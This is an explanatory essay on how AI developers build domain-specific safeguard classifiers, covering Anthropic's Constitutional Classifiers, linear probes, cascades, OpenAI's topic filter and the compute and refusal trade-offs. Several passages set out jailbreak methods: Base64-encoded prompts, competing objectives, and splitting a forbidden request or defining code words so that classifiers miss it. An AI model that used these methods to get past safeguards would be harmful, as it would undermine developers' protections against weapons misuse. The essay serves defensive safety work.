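# Domain-specialised classifiers and general-purpose safeguards for frontier AI models

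## What separates a domain classifier from a general-purpose safeguard?

A safeguard classifier is a model that reads conversations with another AI model and flags those that look dangerous. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, run these classifiers alongside the main model so that safety does not depend on the main model's behaviour alone. A domain classifier covers a single subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, while a general-purpose safeguard is meant to recognise harmful content of any kind, including content about weapons, fraud or harassment.

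### The path of one request

Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot why some strains of influenza spread between people more easily than others. This is ordinary coursework, but a question several steps further into the same subject could help somebody make a weapon.

An input check can read the question before the main model answers it. The check is a classifier that returns a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be dangerous. The student's question should score low and pass.

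The question then reaches the main model, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests, usually by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that this refusal training changes how a model behaves on the surface but leaves its underlying capabilities in place. A model that refuses a blunt request for a pathogen recipe may still have the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt reworded or disguised to get round the refusal) may bring it out. Removing pathogen data before training would also make the model less able to help with vaccines, because virology is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

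Refusal training should change nothing for the student, so the model starts to write, and an output check screens the answer. The policy page of Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, includes an October 2024 plan for such a check. The classifier updates its score with each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of waiting for the whole answer, which keeps the delay short and lets the system cut off a dangerous answer partway through. An output check is useful when an innocent-looking question leads to a harmful answer. The plan also includes slower classifiers that review conversations afterwards, with a model that needs little compute scanning the traffic and a stronger one examining whatever the first flags.

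When a check fires, the developer can block or alter the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer. The developer sets the decision threshold, the score above which the check fires. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier flags, such as the student's question, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. The refusal rate is the share of ordinary traffic that the safeguard blocks. The invented figures below are for a classifier that receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous.

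| Decision threshold | Dangerous requests blocked | False negatives | False positives | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.16% |

At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier wrongly flags only about one harmless request in a hundred, but dangerous requests are so rare that 1,000 of the 1,080 requests it blocks are harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 15 more dangerous requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes this tension as one between recall (the share of dangerous content caught, 80% in the middle row) and precision (the share of flags that are correct, about 7% in that row). Changing the threshold only moves the developer from one row of the table to another. Improving the whole table requires a better classifier, and one way to look for one is to narrow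 its task.

### Two meanings of "specialised"

People who write about safeguards call a classifier "specialised" either because it only does moderation or because it focuses on a particular subject. The Frontier Model Forum lists Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers together as custom-trained classifiers. All three only moderate content, so they are specialised by function. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, usually against a fixed list of harms. ShieldGemma makes separate predictions for different types of harm, and Llama Guard sorts content into the categories of a safety taxonomy that its users can customise. Anthropic ties its Constitutional Classifiers to the threat of chemical and biological weapons, so they are specialised by subject as well as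 function.

Confusing guard models with domain classifiers can lead us to misread evidence. If a guard model does worse than an ordinary language model in a test, we learn something about training a model only to moderate, but very little about whether narrowing the subject helps, because the guard model's subject wasn't narrow.

Two other kinds of classifier make this distinction less clear. A prompted judge is an ordinary general language model asked whether content is harmful. The Forum gives an example in which the whole instruction is a yes-or-no question about whether the text contains harmful content, and reports that even this can achieve high accuracy. A policy-reading classifier is a guard model that takes a written policy as input and judges content against it, so a developer can widen or narrow its scope by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

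| | Any kind of harm | One subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to moderate | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma; a policy-reading classifier with a broad policy | Constitutional Classifiers; a policy-reading classifier with a biology policy |
| Ordinary language model | A prompted judge asked whether content is harmful | A prompted judge asked only about biological weapons |

Everything in the right-hand column counts as a domain classifier here. That includes the prompted judge with a narrow question, because the term covers models prompted to monitor one subject as well as models trained to do so.

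Developers choose a classifier's technical design separately from its scope. Besides separate language models, they use linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and use very little compute. A probe can be trained to detect one subject or harm in general. It generally needs retraining for each new version of the main model, though the retraining can be quick.

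### The parity principle

There is a well-known argument for being suspicious of cheap, narrow classifiers, despite their appeal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes for the failure of refusal training. One is competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. For example, an attacker might order the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, which makes a refusal unlikely to follow.

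The other cause, mismatched generalisation, is more directly relevant to classifiers. A language model first learns from a larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers. It therefore gains abilities that safety training never addressed, and when a harmful request relies on one of those abilities, the model can comply instead of refusing.

Their clearest example uses Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The researchers took 32 harmful prompts based on red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude v1.3 with none. When the researchers encoded the prompts in Base64 and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%. In 91% of cases its output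 was unclear, mostly because it could not understand the request. The other two models' greater capability had made them vulnerable to an attack that rarely worked on the weaker one. An attacker free to try any of 28 attacks on each prompt would have succeeded on all 32 prompts with all three models.

Wei and colleagues drew from this the principle of safety–capability parity, that "safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the underlying model". A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a dangerous request or answer written in it. Each new generation of models has more abilities of this kind. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but the researchers expected that a successor might.

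These models are long out of date, but the argument concerns the gap between a model and its safeguard, which can exist at any level of capability. A more serious reservation is that the experiments measured refusal training inside the models. Wei and colleagues extended the conclusion to separate filters by reasoning from the Base64 case, and wrote only that parity "may be necessary". That reasoning is also incomplete, because a filter can block a message it cannot read, and a developer who blocked every Base64 answer would probably inconvenience few people. Blocking unreadable text works much less well against disguises that look like normal prose, such as swapping sensitive words for synonyms, because the filter has no obvious way to detect that it has missed the meaning.

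Full parity is also expensive because, taken literally, it requires something close to a second frontier model to monitor the first. A weaker proposal, which Wei and colleagues did not make, is parity within a domain, meaning that the safeguard needs to match the model only where errors would be catastrophic. A frontier model can answer questions about tax law and medieval poetry, but a classifier that guards against biological weapons does not need to cover either subject. It must be able to interpret anything the model could say that would help someone build such a weapon.

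The proposal assumes that catastrophic errors cluster in a few subjects that developers can name in advance, and that competence in a subject can be separated from general competence. The Base64 result casts doubt on the second assumption, because reading Base64 is not a biological skill. A classifier with an expert's grasp of virology that can't read Base64 would still miss an encoded question about virology, so parity within biology has to include every language, cipher and phrasing in which the main model can discuss biology. Only experiments can show how much narrower that is than full parity.

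### Why biology and cybersecurity

In their safety frameworks, developers have largely settled which subjects count as catastrophic. These published policies are built on commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of capability. Anthropic calls these conditional, or if-then, commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, gives five criteria for tracking a capability closely. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to a severe harm, and a way to measure models' progress along that path. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be net new, meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost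 with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

These criteria exclude most of what a guard model looks for. Harassment and petty fraud do real damage, but a single instance is far less severe than the criteria require, and people did both without AI. OpenAI says its wider safeguards deal with many such lesser harms. Some graver subjects also fall outside the tracked list. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons among its "research categories", areas where it is still working out the threat, and handles persuasion outside the framework. The last of the five criteria helps explain why developers want classifiers that act during a conversation, since closing an account a week later is little use if nobody can undo the harm.

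Three categories meet the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement at High, the lower of OpenAI's two levels, the framework calls for security controls but not safeguards against misuse by customers. The first two categories are therefore the natural ones for classifiers on user traffic. OpenAI's thresholds for them are summarised below.

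| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |

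OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on uplift, meaning help towards causing harm that a person could not have got from other sources. OpenAI measures this uplift against the tools available in 2021. The High threshold for cyber has more to do with how much attacking one person can do. OpenAI prioritises biology over chemistry in its evaluations because biological threats are potentially more severe.

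Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, sets similar thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep classifier guards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. The second threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and a model meets it if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. For these models, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider set of uses.

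Its table of thresholds has no row for cybersecurity. The remaining rows cover misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and automated research. So the two companies agree on biology but differ on whether cyber capability should have its own formal threshold. The Frontier Model Forum agrees with OpenAI and names advanced cyber threats as one of three primary domains, alongside autonomous AI behaviour and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons).

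OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level. Between those dates, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect what future models can do and where they operate, so the thresholds may change.

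## How is a classifier for one dangerous domain built?

Once a developer has named a dangerous subject, it still has the harder job of teaching a classifier which conversations about that subject are dangerous. Anthropic has described its method in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later version that replaced most of the architecture but kept the same way of making training data.

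Both teams wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that make a model answer most of the forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon needs help with many separate steps and usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. One forbidden answer doesn't get such a person very far, but a jailbreak that works reliably at every step might.

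### Writing the constitution

Developers first write a constitution, a set of rules stating what the classifier should block and allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the method, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues published a full constitution for chemical weapons. The half on harmful content refers to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the chemicals the treaty controls most tightly. The rules forbid conversations about acquiring, producing or formulating these chemicals, or turning them into weapons. They also forbid help with evading controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals, such as suppliers' checks on orders.

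The harmless half is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, including cleaning products, fermentation, the colours of fireworks and school laboratory work, as well as "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons. It also includes everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. The classifier is even meant to treat planning an assassination, creating a ransomware attack and running a Ponzi scheme as harmless, because they are on the same list.

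That last group shows how narrow a domain classifier can be. The chemical weapons classifier learns to let through a request for help with an assassination. Anthropic doesn't want its model to help with that either, but it leaves the request to the model's refusal training and other safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues tested the value of the harmless half by training classifiers with and without the examples generated from it, keeping a fixed pool of other harmless text in both cases. The examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. When they then removed one group of harmless examples at a time, performance fell whichever group they left out, including the group of harmful requests outside chemistry. A classifier seems to learn the boundary of its domain better when its training data includes examples from outside it, even harmful ones.

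### Generating the examples

Real conversations about making nerve agents are rare, and a developer would not want to collect many, so Anthropic has a language model write the training data. This model is "helpful-only", meaning it was trained to be useful but not trained to refuse. Researchers prompt it to write requests covering every category in the constitution, then to write harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

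The researchers then vary the examples without changing their meaning, by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining several of these changes. A classifier that has seen the same forbidden request in many forms should depend less on particular words. In their experiments, robustness generally rose as they added more kinds of variation and more data.

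For the first prototype, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks. They dropped this step for the later chemical weapons version because many of the supposedly harmless examples it produced were so close to forbidden topics that they were hard to distinguish from harmful ones.

The training also covers text that the classifier can't read, such as the Base64 prompts described earlier. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Its instructions are to flag any conversation that teaches the model a cipher, whatever the encoded text contains. The classifier therefore doesn't need to decode the message, but it also blocks people who have innocent reasons for using a cipher.

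### Fine-tuning a small model

The developer then fine-tunes a language model on these examples, which means continuing its training on the narrower task. Anthropic's first prototype used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chemical weapons version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard a newer version of Sonnet. One copy of Haiku checked prompts and another checked answers.

Sharma and colleagues compared three starting points for the classifier and found that the base model, trained only to predict text, worked best. The other two were a model also trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one given further training to be helpful even when that caused harm. The researchers suggest that these two had already learned concepts of harm that conflicted with the constitution. For instance, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful must partly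 unlearn this before it can flag only chemical weapons.

This is some evidence that a broad sense of harm can interfere with a narrow task. It doesn't show that a narrow classifier beats a general-purpose safeguard, because all three classifiers in the experiment were narrow by the time the researchers tested them.

The prompt classifier works by completing a sentence. The researchers place the conversation in a template that describes the task and ends with "The dialog was", and the model learns to continue with the right verdict. The answer classifier has an extra layer that produces a score at every token. Sentence completion was more accurate for answers too, but the researchers chose token-by-token scores because they were easier to use while the main model was still writing.

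Scoring each token complicates training because each example has one label for the whole answer, and a dangerous answer may open with several harmless sentences. Sharma and colleagues first trained the classifier to predict the final label from every point in the text. They then gradually switched to using the highest score so far, which matches how the system behaves in use, since it can't take back a decision to stop. To check whether it stopped soon enough, they cut off a set of attack answers where the classifier flagged them. Harmful information appeared before the cutoff in 1.17% of attempts.

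### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

The developer still has to choose a threshold for the finished classifier. Anthropic does this mainly with ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much. They limited how much of each dataset the system could block, tried many pairs of thresholds for the prompt and answer classifiers, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within those limits.

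Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule for their classifiers, allowing each one to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone. Suppose a developer uses a classifier to score 100,000 ordinary conversations. If the threshold is set just below the hundredth-highest score, the classifier flags 100 of them, or 0.1%. The developer then measures how many attacks score above that threshold.

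Better harmless examples made the classifiers catch more attacks because they lowered the scores of harmless questions. If a question about cleaning products scores nearly as high as one about nerve agents, the developer has to raise the threshold to let the cleaning question through, and some attacks then get through too. When harmless questions score lower, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

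The choice of harmless traffic also matters. Few chats in a general collection contain specialist chemistry questions, so a classifier could meet the 0.1% limit on that collection and still block chemists fairly often. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers blocked a larger share of chemistry questions than of ordinary traffic.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

The 2025 design had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and neither had access to both. Some attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden request across harmless-looking text and having the main model piece it together. Others had the main model answer in a code set up in the prompt, so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

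If a prompt gives harmless names to several controlled substances and the answer uses only those names, the answer will look like a cooking recipe to a classifier that checks only answers. A classifier that checks the whole exchange can detect that the ingredients are not food.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the growing answer in small batches of tokens. Their existing prompt classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too, so they didn't need a new training method.

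In tests by paid attackers, the exchange classifier had serious failures about half as often per attempt as the older pair of classifiers. Access to both the prompt and the answer may not account for all of that improvement, because the exchange classifier was also larger than the model that checked answers in the older system, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues thought this mattered little. How the attacks work is a stronger argument for context, since a classifier of any size that reads only the answer can't interpret a code word defined in the prompt.

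The larger classifier also needed more compute, so the researchers put a lighter one in front of it. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second, an arrangement called a cascade. Because the first stage escalates exchanges instead of refusing them, a false alarm uses some extra compute but doesn't interrupt the user, so the developer can set that stage to flag more exchanges than necessary. In an early version, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. The final version uses a linear probe instead.

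### The linear probe

The main model computes new activations at every token, in each of its layers. If ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe turns their weighted sum into a score zₜ and then into a probability pₜ:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Training the probe means finding good values for W and b. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, +3 to about 95% and −4 to about 2%.

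The probe takes very little compute because the main model has already interpreted the text. It is also one way to address the parity principle, since it works from the main model's own processing, while a small separate classifier may miss something the main model picks up. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 work, claims that the internal activations will be much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's final output. The published experiments support a more modest claim. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters less if a second stage checks what it flags.

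**Smoothing the scores.** A probe produces a new score at every token, and a single token can score high by chance. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this during training by averaging each score with the 15 before it:

aₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the biology student's answer about influenza contains the word "aerosol", and the probe gives these invented scores to 16 tokens around it:

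−4, −4, −4, −4, −4, −4, −4, **+6**, −4, −4, −4, −4, −4, −4, −4, −4

A second answer starts harmlessly and then moves into dangerous instructions:

−4, −4, −4, −4, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3

| | Highest probability for one token | Average score | Probability from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza answer | 99.8% | −3.4 | 3% |
| Dangerous answer | 95% | +1.25 | 78% |

A probe that blocked an answer whenever any single token reached 50% would block both answers. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the harmless answer contains the highest-scoring token. After averaging, only the dangerous answer scores above 50%.

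Averaging also makes the probe slower to react. In this example, the average doesn't rise above zero until after ten dangerous tokens, or perhaps seven or eight words. A wider window would filter out more accidental spikes but take longer to respond. Cunningham and colleagues tried several widths and found that around 16 tokens worked best and that much shorter or longer windows did worse.

On live conversations, the probe instead uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running figure so that older tokens gradually count for less. The system then stores only one number between tokens, rather than the recent scores that the 16-token window requires.

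**Weighting the training loss.** The probe has the same labelling problem as the 2025 answer classifier. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph, but one goes on to explain how to make a weapon and is labelled "harmful", while the other stays harmless and is labelled "harmless". If every token counts equally in training, the probe is trained towards opposite labels for that paragraph, and its estimated probability of harm drifts towards 50%.

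The solution is to give more weight to tokens where the probe already suspects harm. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Cunningham and colleagues used this one:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(aₜ))

wₜ = exp(aₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(aₛ / τ)

Here y is the label for the whole exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The function ℓ is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when a prediction is right and grows quickly when it is confidently wrong. The second line is a softmax, which turns the averaged scores into weights that add up to 1 and gives the highest scores most of the total. The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax favours high scores, from counting only the highest score when τ is very low to counting every token equally when τ is very high. The researchers set τ to 1.

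For example, a harmful exchange might have averaged scores of −4, −4, +1 and +3 at four points, where the first two points are harmless and the probe has scored them correctly. With equal weights, the loss would be about 2.1, and nearly all of it would come from those two points. With softmax weights, they receive less than 0.2% of the weight together and the loss falls to about 0.09, so training barely changes how the probe scores them.

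The same weights also penalise false alarms heavily. If a harmless exchange has averaged scores of −4, −4, −4 and +3, the +3 receives over 99% of the weight, and the loss is about 3.0, compared with 0.8 under equal weights. The heavy penalty reflects the effect on a user, because a single high score is enough to cut off an answer even if the other scores are low.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with each technique alone, with both and with neither. Each technique alone reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the 2025 approach of training on the highest score so far. In that approach, the training signal from each example came from only one token, which could make training unstable. Softmax weights spread the signal over several suspicious tokens.

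### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange while the main model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both are scores of the kind shown above, before conversion into probabilities. Suppose the probe gives an exchange +2 and the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives +1, the final score is 1.55 and the system stops the answer.

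Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's score was still useful alongside that of a more compute-intensive classifier, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Their rankings of the recorded attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate language-model classifiers, so averaging them cancelled more errors. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks on which they reported the results, which usually makes a combination look better than it is. However, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so that result doesn't depend on having picked the best weights.

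If the probe in the cascade gives a dangerous exchange a low score, the exchange never reaches the second classifier, and averaging can't correct the error. The developer therefore needs a low threshold for escalation. In a month of testing on real traffic, the probe escalated about one exchange in twenty.

The constitution supplies the domain, since nothing in these formulas refers to biology or chemistry. The same method could train a classifier to detect fraud if someone wrote a constitution about fraud. Narrowing the scope changes the classifier's training data and which conversations count as harmless when the developer sets the threshold.

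### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses a low-compute first stage for biology, but this stage checks only the topic of the content, not whether it is dangerous. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), in a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the first of two tiers as a "fast, topical classifier model" that decides whether content relates to biology. If it does, the second tier judges the content with a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

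Anthropic's probe screens for signs of harm, so it should give the student's influenza question a low score that triggers no further review. OpenAI's first tier should flag the question because influenza is a biology topic, and the reasoning model should then classify it as coursework and allow it.

Recognising a topic is easier than recognising danger, and a small model can probably do it well. OpenAI's first tier doesn't have to identify which facts about influenza would help somebody make a weapon. However, the second tier, which takes more compute, then has to process a lot of harmless biology, and this is practical only if biology makes up a small part of the traffic. An attacker also has to disguise a request as something other than biology to get past OpenAI's first tier, whereas the request has to look harmless to get past Anthropic's first stage.

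Anthropic and OpenAI also specialise different parts of their systems. Anthropic trains its classifiers on thousands of examples from inside and outside the domain. OpenAI specialises the topic filter and the biology policy, but uses a judge with general reasoning ability. Such a judge should be better at handling arguments or disguises that were not in the training data, but it will cost more to run on each exchange.

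OpenAI activated its biological and chemical safeguards in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a browser and run code. It treated the launch as High capability under its framework, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The general approach seems to have lasted into 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes safety measures similar to those of earlier models in the series, with new protections for cybersecurity. Biological filters were still a separate layer in June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, notes that OpenAI switched the filters off so that the group could test the model's own capabilities.

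### When the government holds the expertise

A private developer can write a constitution about chemical weapons by starting from a public treaty. A constitution about nuclear weapons is harder to write because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. The developer may not know which questions are dangerous, and the officials who do know can't simply tell it.

Anthropic built a nuclear weapons classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, which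 turned it into the classifier.

Testing the classifier also raised a privacy problem, because Anthropic didn't want to give users' conversations to a national security agency. Instead, it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. They repeated this to improve the classifier's precision.

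In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion, but a test of this size is too small to support that conclusion.

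In 2025, Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude conversations. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons at the time, and the classifier produced false positives on some conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught a set of deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

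## How much does narrowing the domain save?

In early 2025, Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model they guarded. A year later, Anthropic put the figure for its newest system at about 1%. Narrowing the domain can't explain the drop, because the newer system also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Three baselines for compute

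The published cost figures use different baselines. The 23.7% figure is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet running without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues estimated it by applying a cost per token to a random sample of Claude.ai traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the cost of their own version of the 2025 design at 100 and compared later systems with it. Their headline claim of a 40-fold saving uses a third baseline, the exchange classifier, which cost 150 on the same scale.

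| System | Relative cost | Rough overhead on the main model | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The figures in the overhead column are converted from this scale by treating 100 as 23.7% of the main model's compute. This gives 0.83% for the production system, close to the announced 1%. An exact match would be surprising, because the 23.7% came from a system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The production system uses about 43 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the 2025 design.

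### Two refusal rates for the older design

Cunningham and colleagues give two earlier refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%. The 0.38% is for the chemical weapons system. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, this increase was not statistically significant.

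The rebuilt CBRN version refused 0.073% of real queries in its first week of use. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same classifier will usually have a lower refusal rate per query than per conversation.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. If the baseline is 0.073% instead, the drop is only 32%. The production system used less compute, but it refused slightly more often than the exchange classifier and the two-stage system.

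### Where the savings came from

Cunningham and colleagues reached the 40-fold saving in compute in three steps. A newer classifier model and a more efficient pipeline cut the exchange classifier's compute to about a third. Two-stage screening brought the total reduction to 5.4-fold, and replacing the smaller first-stage classifier with a linear probe cut the remaining compute by a factor of eight. All of these systems guarded against CBRN weapons, so none of the saving came from a change in scope.

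The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much compute the probe saves. In the two-stage system, the smaller classifier read everything and accounted for about 77% of the system's compute, or 21.4 of the 27.8 points. The larger one read about 10% of the traffic and accounted for the other 6.4. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe attached to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe therefore removes almost all of the 21.4 points. The probe also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the 6.4 points to 3.5.

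Another Anthropic paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with virtually no extra compute.

A narrow domain can still save compute by reducing how many exchanges are escalated. In the production system, each 1% of traffic that the probe escalates adds about 0.64 points to the compute used. Few conversations resemble weapons work, so a CBRN probe needs to escalate few of them, but a general-purpose safeguard of the same design would have to escalate anything that looked like fraud, harassment or any other harm. If that came to 20% of traffic (an invented figure), escalation would add about 13 points, or 3% of the main model's compute. At 50%, it would add about 32 points, or 7.5%.

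On these assumptions, a narrow domain saves between 2% and 7% of the main model's compute. That is worthwhile at a frontier developer's scale, but much less than the improvements in design saved. The estimate may understate the compute a general-purpose safeguard needs, because it assumes that a model the size of Claude Haiku could judge every kind of harm as well as it judges one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, so a developer might need a larger model for the broader task, which would use more compute for each escalated exchange.

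No published experiment appears to test directly how much narrowing the domain saves. A good one would train two classifiers from the same base model with the same compute, one on biological weapons and the other on all harms. It would hold both to the same refusal rate on ordinary traffic and count how many biology attacks each caught. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 existing guard models across eight domains and finds that different models are strong in different domains. But it doesn't compare models that differ only in scope, so its results can't isolate the effect of narrowing.

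The nearest evidence concerns refusals, and comes from three systems that Sharma and colleagues built:

| System | Domain | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | Refused about 44% |
| Improved method | CBRN | Refused about 1.74% |
| Improved method | Chemical weapons only | Added 0.38 percentage points |

Improving the method cut refusals about 25-fold with the domain unchanged. Narrowing the domain coincided with a further fall of more than fourfold. The two figures behind the second fall may not be strictly comparable, because one is a refusal rate and the other is an increase over the unguarded model. The developers also wrote a different constitution for the chemical weapons system, which could have affected refusals independently of breadth. By 2026 the production system covered all of CBRN and refused 0.05% of queries, so a broader domain doesn't have to mean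 a high refusal rate.

### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Google found similar savings in another domain. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. They note that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of running the service. Their probes cost over 10,000 times less than the language-model classifiers they tested.

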